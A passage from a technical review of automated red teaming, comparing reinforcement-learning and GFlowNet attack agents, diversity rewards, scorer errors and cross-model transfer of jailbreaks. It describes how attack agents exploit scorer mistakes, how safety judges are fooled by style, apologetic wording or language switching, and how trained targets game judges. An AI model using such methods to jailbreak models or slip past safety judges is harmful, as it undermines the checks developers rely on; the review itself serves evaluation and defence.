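| Policy gradient with no reward for variety | 98.5%, from almost identical questions |
| Novelty method | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% |
| GFlowNet with smoothing | 85.2% |

On Llama-2-7b-chat, the full method succeeded 62.7% of the time with an average cosine distance of 0.68. Smoothing took about two hours after 42 hours of GFlowNet training, while the novelty method took 103 hours. (Many of the questions also worked on models that the agent had never trained against.)

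The novelty method's result of zero may be consistent with the 196 successful prompts that Hong and colleagues reported against the same Llama-2 model, because they used a different classifier and counted successes over all of training. If that run produced 40,000 questions, as their other instruction-following runs did, 196 is about 0.5% of them. The examples they printed are also weak. In one, the target politely denies that college football exists, and the classifier gives this a 51% probability of being toxic. A different scorer could easily have rejected most of the 196.

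### Separate goals with their own rewards

HARM and the Commonwealth Bank's program both vary the questions by supplying the agent with an opening question or a goal. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, develops this idea. A language model writes thousands of goals, each with a criterion for success, such as "explains in detail how to embezzle money". The agent receives a goal and an example question, and a judge checks the target's answer against that goal's criterion. An agent that always asks the same question should therefore fail at nearly every goal.

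Two further rewards keep the questions apart. One pays the agent for staying close to its example, since the examples are already varied. The other applies when the agent makes several attempts at one goal, and it pays for each attempt that differs from the earlier ones:

R_div = 1 − max over earlier attempts t of cos( φ_style(x_t), φ_style(x) )

φ_style is the question's embedding after the program has removed the part that the goals' embeddings can account for. What remains should reflect the manner of the question more than its subject. Without this step, an agent could earn the reward by changing the topic and reusing the same trick. The program multiplies the rewards instead of adding them, so the agent can't ignore one and make up for it with another.

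Beutel and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. They used a general moderation classifier to determine which attempts counted as successes.

| Agent | Success rate | Average cosine distance | Distance in style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
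| Novelty method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, one attempt in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The methods with goals do better than the novelty method on both measures, but most of their successes had little to do with the goals. Judged by the goals' own criteria, the success rate was 15% for the agent trained on single attempts and only 3% for those trained on several. This is probably because the score for success was the average of the scores from the goal's judge and the moderation classifier, so an agent could ignore its goal and still get half the maximum score. Multiplying these two scores as well would have removed that partial reward, but successes would then have been rarer and harder to learn from.

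A second experiment, in which agents learned to write prompt injections, supports this explanation. A goal might be to make the target include a certain phrase in its reply. No general classifier can recognise success at this, so the goal's criterion was the only test. The trained agents succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained agent, and their injections were almost as varied, with cosine distances of 0.20 or 0.21 compared with 0.23. Separate goals seem to preserve variety well, as long as the agent has no other way to earn the reward.

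### Changing the target during training

*Active Attacks* removes the weaknesses the agent has already found in the target, without changing the agent's objective. After every 1,000 training steps, the program fine-tunes the target to refuse the questions that have worked so far. Their safety scores then rise, so exp(−s̄(x)/β) in the formula for the optimum shrinks to about its value for any refused question. If A and its rewordings stop working, B becomes the best question available.

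The program also resets the agent to its starting weights and empties its store of old questions. Otherwise the agent would begin each round still tuned to a weakness that no longer exists. The program keeps the successful questions from every round in a separate collection, and a final agent learns to imitate all of them. When the training method was a GFlowNet, the repairs added 78 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours.

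The results give little sign that the later rounds found weaknesses that the repairs had introduced. The table shows how often the final agents' questions succeeded against the unrepaired targets, averaged over three runs.

| Target | Novelty method | GFlowNet | GFlowNet with Active Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 66% | 91% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 93% | 99% | 86% |
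| gemma-3-4b-it | 67% | 98% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 98% |

Changing the target costs between 1 and 14 percentage points of success compared with the plain GFlowNet. In return, the questions for the Qwen model covered six of eleven categories of harm, while the published samples from each of the other reinforcement-learning methods all fell into one. The paper also reports ordinary cosine distances. With a guard model called HarmAug-Guard as the scorer, the plain GFlowNet succeeded 82.0% of the time with a distance of 0.47, and the version with a changing target succeeded 87.4% of the time with a distance of 0.53. (It prints the same 87.35%, with the same margin, for what should be a different scorer, so one of those entries may be a mistake.)

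The novelty method works well against some of the newer targets in the table, so the earlier verdict on it needs revising. Its averages for Qwen and gemma-3 combine very different runs. Gemma-3 resisted 33.3% of the questions on average, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points over three runs, which is the result when one run fails completely and the other two succeed every time. The numbers for Qwen fit the same pattern, and the method's success rate in Beutel and colleagues' tests also varied widely, by 42 points either way. The method can work but is unreliable, so a developer who tries it should train several agents.

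### How the measures can mislead

Self-BLEU measures how many of each question's runs of, say, two to five words also appear in the other questions, then averages the results. An agent can lower the score by swapping in synonyms without finding a new weakness in the target. Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the number of questions, because a larger set contains more possible matches, so Hong and colleagues always compare samples of 100 questions.

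Average embedding distance is harder to inflate with synonyms, but Beutel and colleagues found that agents could raise it by adding arbitrary text to their questions, so the researchers penalise length. An agent can also raise it by varying a detail that makes no difference. In *Active Attacks*, the plain GFlowNet scored fairly high on cosine distance, yet its printed questions are all about how to find out where somebody lives or is.

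The average distance detects a severe collapse well, but it also has a mathematical limit, because it hardly distinguishes ten kinds of failure from a hundred. If the questions fall into k equally common groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, the average distance is 1 − 1/k. This gives 0.5 for two groups, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

Failed questions can also inflate measured variety. The distance of 0.85 in Lee and colleagues' test came from an agent that never succeeded. Hong and colleagues avoid this by measuring variety only among questions whose answers pass a given harm score, and comparisons between agents need the same filter. Distances from different papers aren't comparable, since they depend on the embedding model and the task. The most varied agent in Beutel and colleagues' tests scored 0.24, which would be a severe collapse in variety on Lee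 and colleagues' scale.

*Active Attacks* proposes counting categories instead. A guard model assigns each question to one of eleven kinds of harm or to "non-toxic", and the measure is the share of pairs that fall into different categories. Rewording a question no longer raises the score, but adding harmless questions can. An agent that asks about one kind of harm half the time and makes small talk the other half scores 0.5, the same as an agent that finds two real weaknesses. One of the successful attacks printed in the paper is a question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the target answered sensibly. It counts as a separate category, "specialized advice".

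Another problem with the novelty method is that its reward includes the same two quantities researchers use to measure variety. Beutel and colleagues read its questions and found them "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their seemingly high scores.

A more direct test is to train the target to refuse one agent's questions and see whether another agent's still work. In *Active Attacks*, after the Qwen model learned to refuse the plain GFlowNet's questions, 31% of the questions from the version with a changing target still succeeded. When the model learned to refuse that version's questions instead, 0.07% of the plain GFlowNet's succeeded. The paper presents this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the ratio is that large mostly because the denominator is close to zero, and the 31% had a standard deviation of 26 points. Still, the developer cares whether one set of questions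 exposes weaknesses that the other missed, and this test measures that.

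## When the agent exploits errors in the scorer

Varied questions are of little use if the target answers them safely but the scorer rates the answers as unsafe. Reward exploitation occurs when the agent learns to cause these errors and earns a high reward from them instead of from unsafe answers. Its measured attack success rate is then misleadingly high.

### False alarms, off-target successes and missed harms

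A false alarm is a harmless answer that the scorer rates as unsafe, such as a refusal that repeats the wording of a violent request. An off-target success is an answer with a real fault, but not the one in the agent's goal. For example, the goal may be to get a bank's assistant to recommend a particular share, but the scorer may count a rude answer as a success. A missed harm is an unsafe answer that the scorer rates as safe.

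Training teaches the agent to ask more of the questions that cause false alarms and off-target successes, because these earn reward, and to avoid questions that cause missed harms, which earn none. A developer who reads every reported success will find the first two kinds of error but not the missed harms, because the scorer didn't count those as successes.

Exploitation means that training has made the scorer's errors more common, so a developer has to compare error rates early and late in a run. Liu and colleagues point out that an error in the records doesn't prove exploitation. The scorer may have made the same mistakes before training.

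### Why a reported success means less on a safer target

Let p be the share of answers that are really unsafe. If a scorer flags 90% of unsafe answers and 1% of safe ones, the share of flagged answers that are really unsafe is:

0.9p / ( 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p) )

| Answers really unsafe | Reported attack success rate | Flagged answers really unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
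| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% |

The scorer is equally good in every row, but on the safest target, 99 of every 100 reported successes are false alarms because the scorer has so many safe answers to mislabel as unsafe.

The reported success rate also stops falling at about 1%. If a developer repairs a model and cuts its real failures from 0.1% to 0.01%, the reported rate hardly changes, and the repair seems to have failed. Solving for p gives a correction:

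p = (reported rate − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01)

The formula works well when failures are common. When they are rare, its estimate depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. With a reported rate of 1.09%, the formula gives p = 0.1% if the false-alarm rate is 1%, but about 0.2% if it is 0.9%. The developer also has to measure the false-alarm rate on the trained agent's questions, because training can change it greatly.

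### Why training makes false alarms more common

A false-alarm rate of 1% is an average, so the scorer may be right about nearly all questions and still be wrong most of the time about a few odd ones. The agent is rewarded for finding those. In the invented example below, the scorer detects every unsafe answer. The last column uses the formula for the best possible agent, with β set to 0.1.

| Kind of question | Answers flagged | Starting share | Share after training |
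| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe answers that the scorer often misjudges | 60% | 1.7% | 86% |
| A real weakness that shows one time in five | 20% | 1.7% | 2% |
| Everything else | 0% | 96.7% | 12% |

Before the agent is trained, the scorer flags 1% of safe answers. After training, it flags 52%, although only the questions have changed. The real weakness hardly becomes more common and accounts for less than 1% of the flagged answers.

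The offset c(x) from the section on safety reward models is one cause of such misjudged questions, because it lowers the score of every answer to a question, including good ones.

Random scoring errors also make the agent look more successful than it is. If the target refuses every candidate question equally firmly, selection still keeps the one with the lowest safety score. With independent, normally distributed errors, that score is on average 1.0 standard deviation too low for 4 candidates and 1.8 too low for 16. Drawing more candidates, which normally improves a search, only makes the selected question's score more misleading in this case.

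A quick check is to repeat the question that produced the low score and score the target's new answer. A low score that came from chance probably won't recur. A systematic scoring error will recur every time, so a repeated low score doesn't prove that the target has a real weakness.

Research on training assistants has measured how this kind of error grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised assistants against the smaller models and watched both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed these curves:

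- for best-of-N selection: d · (α − β′ · d)
- for reinforcement learning: d · (α − β′ · log d)

Here α and β′ are constants fitted separately for each method. On the first curve, the true score peaks at d = α / (2β′), and optimising further makes the assistant worse. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the damage. A KL penalty worked mostly like stopping early, since it didn't improve the true score at a given distance.

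The problem is probably worse for a red-team agent because it chooses the questions and can search all of them for the scorer's mistakes. HARM's selection limits how far the agent can move in one pass. With four candidates, d can't exceed 0.8, but reinforcement learning over many rounds has no such limit.

### A truth classifier that the agent fooled

In their GPT-3 experiment, Casper and colleagues trained an agent to elicit obvious falsehoods. They compared scorers by repeating the training with classifiers from three sources.

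| Source of the classifiers' labels | Called false before training | Called false after training | What the agent elicited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CREAK, a ready-made set of true and false claims | 61% | 95% | Abusive or violent text |
| People's labels for GPT-3's own statements | 30% | 74% | Text about American politics |
| ChatGPT's labels for the same statements | 17% | 76% | Abusive text and strings resembling code |

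The CREAK classifiers had the highest reported success rate, but the text they rewarded did not appear especially likely to be untrue. Most of it made no claim that could be true or false. CREAK has 11,547 claims, each labeled true or false, so its classifiers had no training examples of text that is neither.

Even before the agent's training began, the CREAK classifiers labeled 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, while human labelers marked 22% false. The classifiers' accuracy on CREAK's own validation data, 78% for true claims and 75% for false ones, did not reveal this problem.

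For the second set of classifiers, Casper and colleagues collected 20,000 statements from GPT-3 and had two people label each one as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. They added the third label after looking at what the model wrote, and they consider it important for preventing exploitation. With this label available, people don't have to call an insult true or false.

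But the agent still learned to elicit nonsense when ChatGPT labelled the same statements with the same three options, so the third label wasn't enough. The main difference was the labels themselves, since ChatGPT agreed with the human label on only 54% of the statements.

A developer who chose a scorer by validation accuracy would have picked the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels, which failed. They recognised 63% of the false statements in their validation data and 58% of the "neither" statements, while the classifiers trained on human labels recognised 44% and 19%. The human labels were harder to predict, partly because the two labellers agreed only 60.5% of the time, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

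The evidence against the ready-made classifiers is stronger than the evidence for the ones trained on human labels. The 74% figure comes from the same classifiers that supplied the reward, and many of the printed completions are garbled fragments of political news. The training data also contained almost no politics. None of its false statements mentioned Republicans, and only one mentioned Barack Obama. Casper and colleagues conclude that the classifiers generalised to an unfamiliar subject, but the agent may instead have found a subject on which the classifiers were unreliable.

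### Refusals that scored as hate speech

Lee and colleagues had a similar failure with a much better-behaved target. They trained their GFlowNet agent against Llama-2-7b-chat using a hate speech classifier as the scorer, then rated the results with Llama Guard. In all four examples in an appendix, the agent generates a request for something hateful or violent, and the target refuses. Three of the requests are against people with invented names.

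| Example | Target's answer | Probability of harm, hate-speech classifier | Probability of harm, Llama Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Refusal | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Refusal | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Refusal | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Refusal | 0.72 | 0.01 |

The classifier probably reacted to the wording. It receives the question as well as the answer, and each refusal repeats part of the request before turning it down. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

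All four questions are short and readable, so a penalty for unnatural wording wouldn't have excluded them. Lee and colleagues warn that giving the harm score too much weight would push the agent towards strange text that the classifier misjudges. A KL penalty helps with that, but not when the classifier misjudges an ordinary sentence.

Subtracting the score of a standard refusal, as described in the section on safety reward models, might have worked better here. If a standard refusal of the same question also scores about 0.9, the difference is close to zero and the agent gets almost no reward.

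Lee and colleagues saw the same exploitation when they trained agents with plain policy gradients and with the novelty method, so it wasn't specific to GFlowNets, but it did depend on the target. They kept the hate-speech classifier as the scorer for GPT-2 and Dolly, which give many toxic answers, and switched to Llama Guard for the safety-tuned models. This fits the base-rate calculation, which shows that a scorer good enough for a weak target can be useless for a strong one.

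The four examples show that the failure happens, but the appendix doesn't report how often. Llama Guard is itself an automatic scorer, though anyone who reads the four answers can confirm that they are refusals.

### Real faults credited to the wrong goal

The Commonwealth Bank's records contain off-target successes. Its main judge was Claude Opus 4.8, a large model from Anthropic, which gave each answer a compliance score and a written reason. Liu and colleagues searched for successes where the reason suggested that the fault might not match the goal, and found 274. One author then read the goal, success criterion and target's answer in each case, and found that the target never did what the goal described.

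The bank's scorers for specific policies already receive the goal and its criterion, and they reject successes that the judge attributes to something else. This rule doesn't help when the judge misattributes a success.

Off-target successes can also affect which goals the agent works on. Liu and colleagues warn that a wrongly credited goal may come up again, because the bank's program doesn't limit repeated goals.

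Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, receives the policy, the attack and the reply, and estimates whether the reply breaks the policy. It rejected 223 of the 274 cases (81%). This is evidence that a second judge can correct the first, but Jev is less useful the more real successes it also rejects.

The paper's other test allows a rough estimate of how many real successes Jev rejects. On a broader set of recorded answers, Jev rejected 33.5% of the successes that Opus had credited. If 10% of those successes were off-target and Jev rejected 81% of them, as in the audit, then it must have rejected about 28% of the real successes. Jev ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.974 against Opus's labels, so a lower threshold could probably recover many of the real successes, but it would also let through more false ones.

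The audit has clear limits:

- The 274 cases are not a random sample, so they give no estimate of how common off-target successes are.
- The search relied on the judge's written reasons and would miss an error with a convincing explanation.
- Only one person reviewed the cases, and that person knew they were suspect.
- Liu and colleagues haven't trained an agent with Jev as the scorer, so its effect on learning is unknown.

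The two judges' rates of agreement with Opus are not directly comparable, because their test sets contained different shares of successes. Jev agreed with Opus on 80.3% of the answers, while Laya, a small open model that Liu and colleagues had trained on Opus's labels, agreed on 92.3%. The published precision, recall and agreement figures imply that successes made up about 58% of Jev's test set and 21% of Laya's. With the same error rates on Laya's mix of answers, Jev would also have agreed with Opus about 92% of the time.

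### Checking that the question is valid

Sometimes the scorer checks the wrong thing. For example, one of the bank's targets is a personal data detector, and the agent has to write a text containing a given name or phone number in a form that the detector misses. A scorer that uses only the detector's output would also reward the agent for leaving the number out or changing a digit, which is the easiest way to get a text past the detector.

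The bank's program therefore checks the text for the exact value and gives no reward if it is missing. However, this may reject a real evasion that has odd characters or separators in the number. Liu and colleagues compared more flexible checks on 800 texts the agent had written.

| Checker | Valid attacks rejected | Invalid attacks accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier language-model checker | 11.0% | 13.5% |
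| Text recognition with a matching rule | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Accepting an invalid attack is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because the agent can learn to repeat the invalid attack. Rejecting a valid attack mostly wastes a good example. If few texts contain the right value, wrongly accepted attacks can earn a large share of the rewards even at a 2.5% error rate, for the same reason as in the base-rate table.

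### Rewards that require the right goal

Two studies from June 2026 build the goal into the reward by multiplication. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, train an agent to rewrite harmful requests and give it this reward:

R = (1 − r) · (s + c)/2 · I

In this formula, r is 1 if the target refuses and 0 otherwise, s measures how specific the answer is, and c measures how convincing it is. I is a judge's rating of how fully the answer fulfills the original request. All the scores run from 0 to 1.

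Averaging the two scores would let the agent make up for missing the goal with a high score for the answer, as probably happened to Beutel and colleagues. Suppose one question gets a fluent answer on a harmless topic, which scores 1.0 for the answer and 0 for the goal. Another gets a weak answer to the real request, which scores 0.4 and 0.5. The averages are 0.50 and 0.45, so the agent would learn to change the subject. The products are 0 and 0.20, so multiplying the scores would favor the real request.

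*Learning to Attack and Defend* uses a similar reward. A judge rates the answer from 0 to 10 for relevance to the goal (a), harm (c) and detail (d), and the reward is a · (c + d) / 200. An irrelevant answer gets no reward. But a relevant, detailed and completely harmless answer gets 10 · (0 + 10) / 200 = 0.5, so the formula still rewards a good explanation of why something is dangerous. Multiplying all three ratings would fix this, but fewer answers would get a useful reward.

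The same study gives the agent a second reward for keeping its question faithful to the goal. A fixed rule sets this reward to zero if the agent's message contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which usually mean that the agent has written the harmful material itself. The researchers describe writing it as a common failure in conversations of several turns. They also had to stop the target from gaming the scorer when they trained it alongside the agent. Switching languages could hide an unsafe answer from the judge, so the target gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin.

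Neither study tests its goal requirement by removing it, so the evidence for the requirement is mostly the reasoning above. Markasserithodi and colleagues do compare their goal judge with human ratings. Three of them rated 100 answers, and the judge's scores correlated with their average rating at 0.84. Those answers came from untrained models, people and synthetic examples. Training will push an agent towards answers on which the judge and people disagree, so the correlation may be lower for a trained agent's answers.

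Their later results show how an agent can meet such a requirement weakly. They alternated between training the agent and repairing the target for three rounds. The table shows averages over their two test sets. The overall score is zero for refusals and otherwise reflects how specific and convincing the answer is.

| Round | Answers that weren't refusals | How convincing, from 1 to 5 | Overall score, from 0 to 1 |
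| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 4.79 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 62% | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 76% | 2.38 | 0.22 |

The repaired target gave more answers, but they contained less. The average score of an answer that wasn't a refusal fell from about 0.92 to 0.29. Read alone, the second column gives the false impression that the target had become more vulnerable.

Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the reward works, because the agent can no longer get past the target while keeping to the goal. But the training method may also have encouraged the empty answers. Standard GRPO, which lacks the 0.1 in the bank's formula, gives one vague answer among seven refusals the same advantage it would give a perfect success.

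### Held-out scorers and human labels

A second scorer is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first scorer's. For the target that gives unsafe answers 0.1% of the time, only 8% of the answers the first scorer flags are real failures. If a held-out scorer has the same accuracy but independent errors, 89% of the answers that both scorers flag are real failures. If the held-out scorer instead repeats half of the first scorer's false alarms, only 14% are.

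Llama Guard did this job well for Lee and colleagues. So did the classifier that Casper and colleagues trained on human labels, which didn't rate the printed CREAK examples as false. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge and tested with a separate classifier from HarmBench, so its success rates of up to 91% are less likely to come from exploiting scorer errors than those of a study that used one scorer throughout. The separate classifier was particularly useful because GPT-4.1 was also the target, and a model may have the same blind spots as judge and as target.

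A held-out scorer gradually becomes less useful if a developer keeps using it to choose between agents, because each choice favours an agent that the scorer happens to overrate, as best-of-N selection does.

Human labels are the best check on both false flags and missed harms. If people label 100 randomly chosen flagged answers, the margin of error for the share that are actually unsafe is at most about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to expose a failure like the CREAK one. To find missed harms, people have to read answers that the scorer passed. If 0.1% of these are unsafe, a developer needs to read about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Concentrating on subjects where the scorer has little training data would take less reading, but it wouldn't give an overall rate.

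### Judges under adversarial pressure

Tests show that it can be easy to make safety judges miss harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of harmful answers but kept them harmful, and the share that judges passed as safe rose by as much as 24 percentage points. When the researchers altered the answers specifically to fool the judges, some judges passed every harmful one.

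In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven language models judge which source of answers was safer. Apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%, and larger models weren't consistently more robust.

A red-team agent isn't rewarded for making unsafe answers look safe, so it won't seek out these errors. But its questions can still cause them by influencing the target's style. If a question gets the target to give harmful advice in an apologetic tone and the judge rates the answer as safe, the agent learns to stop asking a question that worked. The problem is more serious when a developer also trains the target on the judge's scores, because the target is then directly rewarded for sounding safe.

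### Ensembles and retraining

A common suggestion is to use several scorers. For a red-team agent, the cautious version is to reward a question only if every scorer rates the answer as unsafe, or equivalently to use the highest safety score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the corresponding rule for assistants in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), and found that it nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N selection and reduced it in reinforcement learning.

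In red teaming, the method requires running several scorers on every answer, and it misses more unsafe answers. If five scorers each detect 90% of unsafe answers and their errors are independent, only 59% of unsafe answers are flagged by all five.

Using several scorers does little when they share the same errors. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles reduce reward exploitation without eliminating it, because all the members can make the same mistake. In Casper and colleagues' red-teaming experiment, each of the three scorers was an ensemble of five classifiers trained on the same data, and the agent still fooled two of the three ensembles. Models from different makers with different training data should do better, but *Safer or Luckier?* found that even its best panels of judges remained sensitive to superficial wording.

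Retraining the scorer addresses its errors directly. After a run, people label a sample of the agent's successes, and the developer adds the false ones to the scorer's training data as safe answers. The developer then retrains the scorer and trains a new agent against it. One round is unlikely to be enough, since the new agent will search for whatever errors remain. If Casper and colleagues had labelled their agent's results, they would have had the political examples that their training data lacked.

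The labels have to come from people, or at least from a better judge than the one that made the errors. Training Laya on Opus's labels raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%, but if Opus credits off-target successes, a model that copies its labels will tend to credit them too. Liu and colleagues didn't test Laya on the 274 audited cases. That test would take little effort, and a developer should see the result before using such a model to assign the reward.

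## How specific the agent is to its target, and what can be compared

Even when an agent's successes are all real, the same questions might work on most models, not just the target it trained on. If so, a developer can reuse an old agent instead of paying to train a new one. Otherwise, each target needs its own agent, and the success rates of two targets come from different sets of questions.

### The agent-by-target test

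To test for tailoring, a developer would train one agent on each of K targets, with the same starting model, scorer and number of questions. Every agent then attacks every target. Let S_ij be the share of agent i's questions that succeed on target j, according to a held-out scorer. The home advantage D is the agents' average success on their own targets minus their average success on the others:

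D = (1/K) · Σ_i S_ii − (1/(K(K − 1))) · Σ_{i≠j} S_ij

One agent's results can't replace the full table, because they don't show whether the agent is tailored to its target or the target is just weaker. Suppose an agent trained on target A succeeds 60% of the time on A and 20% on B. If the agent trained on B has the same success rates, A is the weaker target and D is zero. If B's agent instead gets 30% on A and 50% on B, D is 30 points.

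Some agents are better than others on every target, and some targets are weaker against every agent, regardless of tailoring. If these effects are additive, they contribute equally to both averages, so the difference between the averages is only the extra success that an agent has against the target it was trained on.

HARM's results can't fill in such a table because Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained one agent for all three targets. The closest published results are one row of the table and a two-by-two version of it.

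### Agents trained on one target and moved to ten others

Lee and colleagues trained agents on Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google, and put 1,024 questions from each agent to ten other models. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five runs. The first column of results is for questions written by GPT-2 with five harmful examples in its prompt and no further training.

| Target | GPT-2, untrained | Plain reinforcement learning | GFlowNet with smoothing |
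| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2b-it (used in training) | 18.3% | 98.5% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 17.5% | 0% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 24.9% | 0% | 67.8% |
| Starling-7b-beta | 27.3% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 25.5% | 90.8% | 66.6% |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 19.6% | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3-70b-instruct | 20.3% | 0% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 8.5% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 8.1% | 0% | 27.4% |
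| Llama-2-13b-chat | 7.9% | 0% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 7.7% | 0% | 22.9% |

The GFlowNet agent, which learns to ask many different questions, did best against Gemma-2b-it, the model it was trained on, but this could be because Gemma-2b-it is a weak target. Comparing the agent with untrained GPT-2 on each target partly corrects for this. The agent succeeded 4.7 times as often as untrained GPT-2 on Gemma-2b-it, 4.4 times as often on Gemma-1.1-2b-it, an updated version of the same model, and 2.5 to 3.5 times as often on the other nine. The lower ratios on weak targets mean little, because an untrained success rate of 27% can't rise 4.7-fold. But the untrained rates on Llama-3-8b-instruct and the Llama-2 models were low enough to rise that much, and the ratios there were still only 3.0 to 3.5. The agent therefore seems somewhat fitted to Gemma-2b-it, and almost as well fitted to Gemma-1.1-2b-it.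 The correction is rough because a model may be less vulnerable to untrained GPT-2's kind of question than to the agent's.

In another test, Lee and colleagues trained an agent against Llama-2-7b-chat and put its questions to GPT-4o, a much more capable model from OpenAI. About 65% of the questions worked on GPT-4o, compared with 62.7% on Llama-2-7b-chat, so the agent did no measurably better on the model it was trained against. But there were no other agents for comparison, so GPT-4o might just have been weak against questions of this kind.

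### When narrowness is only mode collapse

The agent trained by plain reinforcement learning looks far more specialised, but its 1,024 questions were almost identical. They succeeded 98.45% of the time on the model it was trained to attack, 90.81% of the time on one Mistral model and never on the other nine. On most targets, a single question either nearly always works or nearly always fails. Training selected the agent's question because it worked on the original target, and its success on other models depends on whether they happen to share the same weakness.

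The pattern of failures also doesn't look like a fit to Gemma-2b-it. The question failed every time on Gemma-1.1-2b-it and worked on a larger model from another company. (If the five runs were five separately trained agents, each would have had to settle on a question with the same odd pattern, so they are more likely five samples from one agent.)

A collapsed agent could therefore get a very high D in the agent-by-target test after finding only one weakness per target. A developer can guard against this by removing near-duplicates before computing the table, then counting how many clearly different questions work on the agent's own target and fail on the others, which would be about one for a collapsed agent.

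The same doubt applies to OpenAI's agents that trained against one unchanging target. Wallace and colleagues observed that these agents were also more likely to collapse, so what looks like tailoring to the target may partly be collapse.

For varied attacks, transfer does seem to follow the similarity between models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) measured how well a fixed set of attacks transferred between 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. To measure similarity, the researchers took 10,000 ordinary prompts, found the 100 others that each model internally represented as most similar to each prompt, and checked how much these sets overlapped between two models. Attacks transferred well between every pair with high overlap. Some strong attacks also transferred between dissimilar models, so low overlap doesn't guarantee that an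 old agent will fail. The study used existing attacks and trained no agents, but the GFlowNet agent's 77.2% on Gemma-1.1-2b-it fits the pattern.

### Two targets, with the trained parts swapped

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2026) trained a selector for each of two targets and tested each selector on both. The selector is the only trained part, a network with about 2,200 weights, which is much smaller than a red-team agent. It chooses instructions from a public collection of harmful requests and known tactics, and a fixed language model uses them to write the attacks. Over 10,000 attempts, the selector learns which combinations work on its target. The researchers then used each trained selector on the other target for 5,000 attempts without further training.

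| Where the selector learned | Success on Mistral-7B | Success on Llama-3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.5% | 45.0% |
| Nowhere (random instructions) | 25.2% | 8.8% |

The home advantage is 10.4 points, and nearly all of it comes from Llama-3-70B. On Mistral-7B, the selector trained on another model did almost as well as the one trained on Mistral-7B itself. In a second version, set to explore more, the home advantage was only 1.1 points, and the selector trained on Mistral-7B did better on Llama-3-70B (18.4%) than the one trained on Llama-3-70B (15.5%).

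These figures probably understate a selector's advantage on the target it was trained against. Its success rate on that target covers all 10,000 training attempts, including the early ones, before it had learned anything, while the rate on other targets comes only from a finished selector. This may be why a transferred selector scored higher. Zymet and colleagues also don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so the 1.1-point difference could easily be chance. A small selector also has less freedom to specialise than a language model that writes its own questions.

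The choice of training target mattered too. Averaged over both targets, the selector trained on the more resistant Llama-3-70B succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 41% for the other selector. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also reports that agents trained against a relatively strong target were more effective on unseen models, so it used GPT-4.1 to train the agents that had no co-trained target. A developer who can train only one agent should probably use the strongest target against which the agent still succeeds often enough to learn.

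### What tailoring costs

Training against Llama-2-7b-chat took Lee and colleagues 127 hours with plain reinforcement learning and 44 hours with both stages of the GFlowNet method. Ten targets of that size would take about 18 days with the faster method on the same hardware. Using a small selector doesn't avoid this computation, because most of it goes into running the other models. Zymet and colleagues needed 70 to 84 GPU hours for Mistral-7B and 100 to 120 for Llama-3-70B.

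Lee and colleagues found a faster way to adapt an agent to a new target. They keep the questions written during the long first stage, ask the new target those questions and score its answers. They then repeat only the smoothing stage, which takes about two hours, using the questions that worked on the new target. For ten targets, this would cut the training time to about two and a half days, plus the time each target takes to answer the stored questions. Those answers are easy to generate in large batches because no training happens in between.

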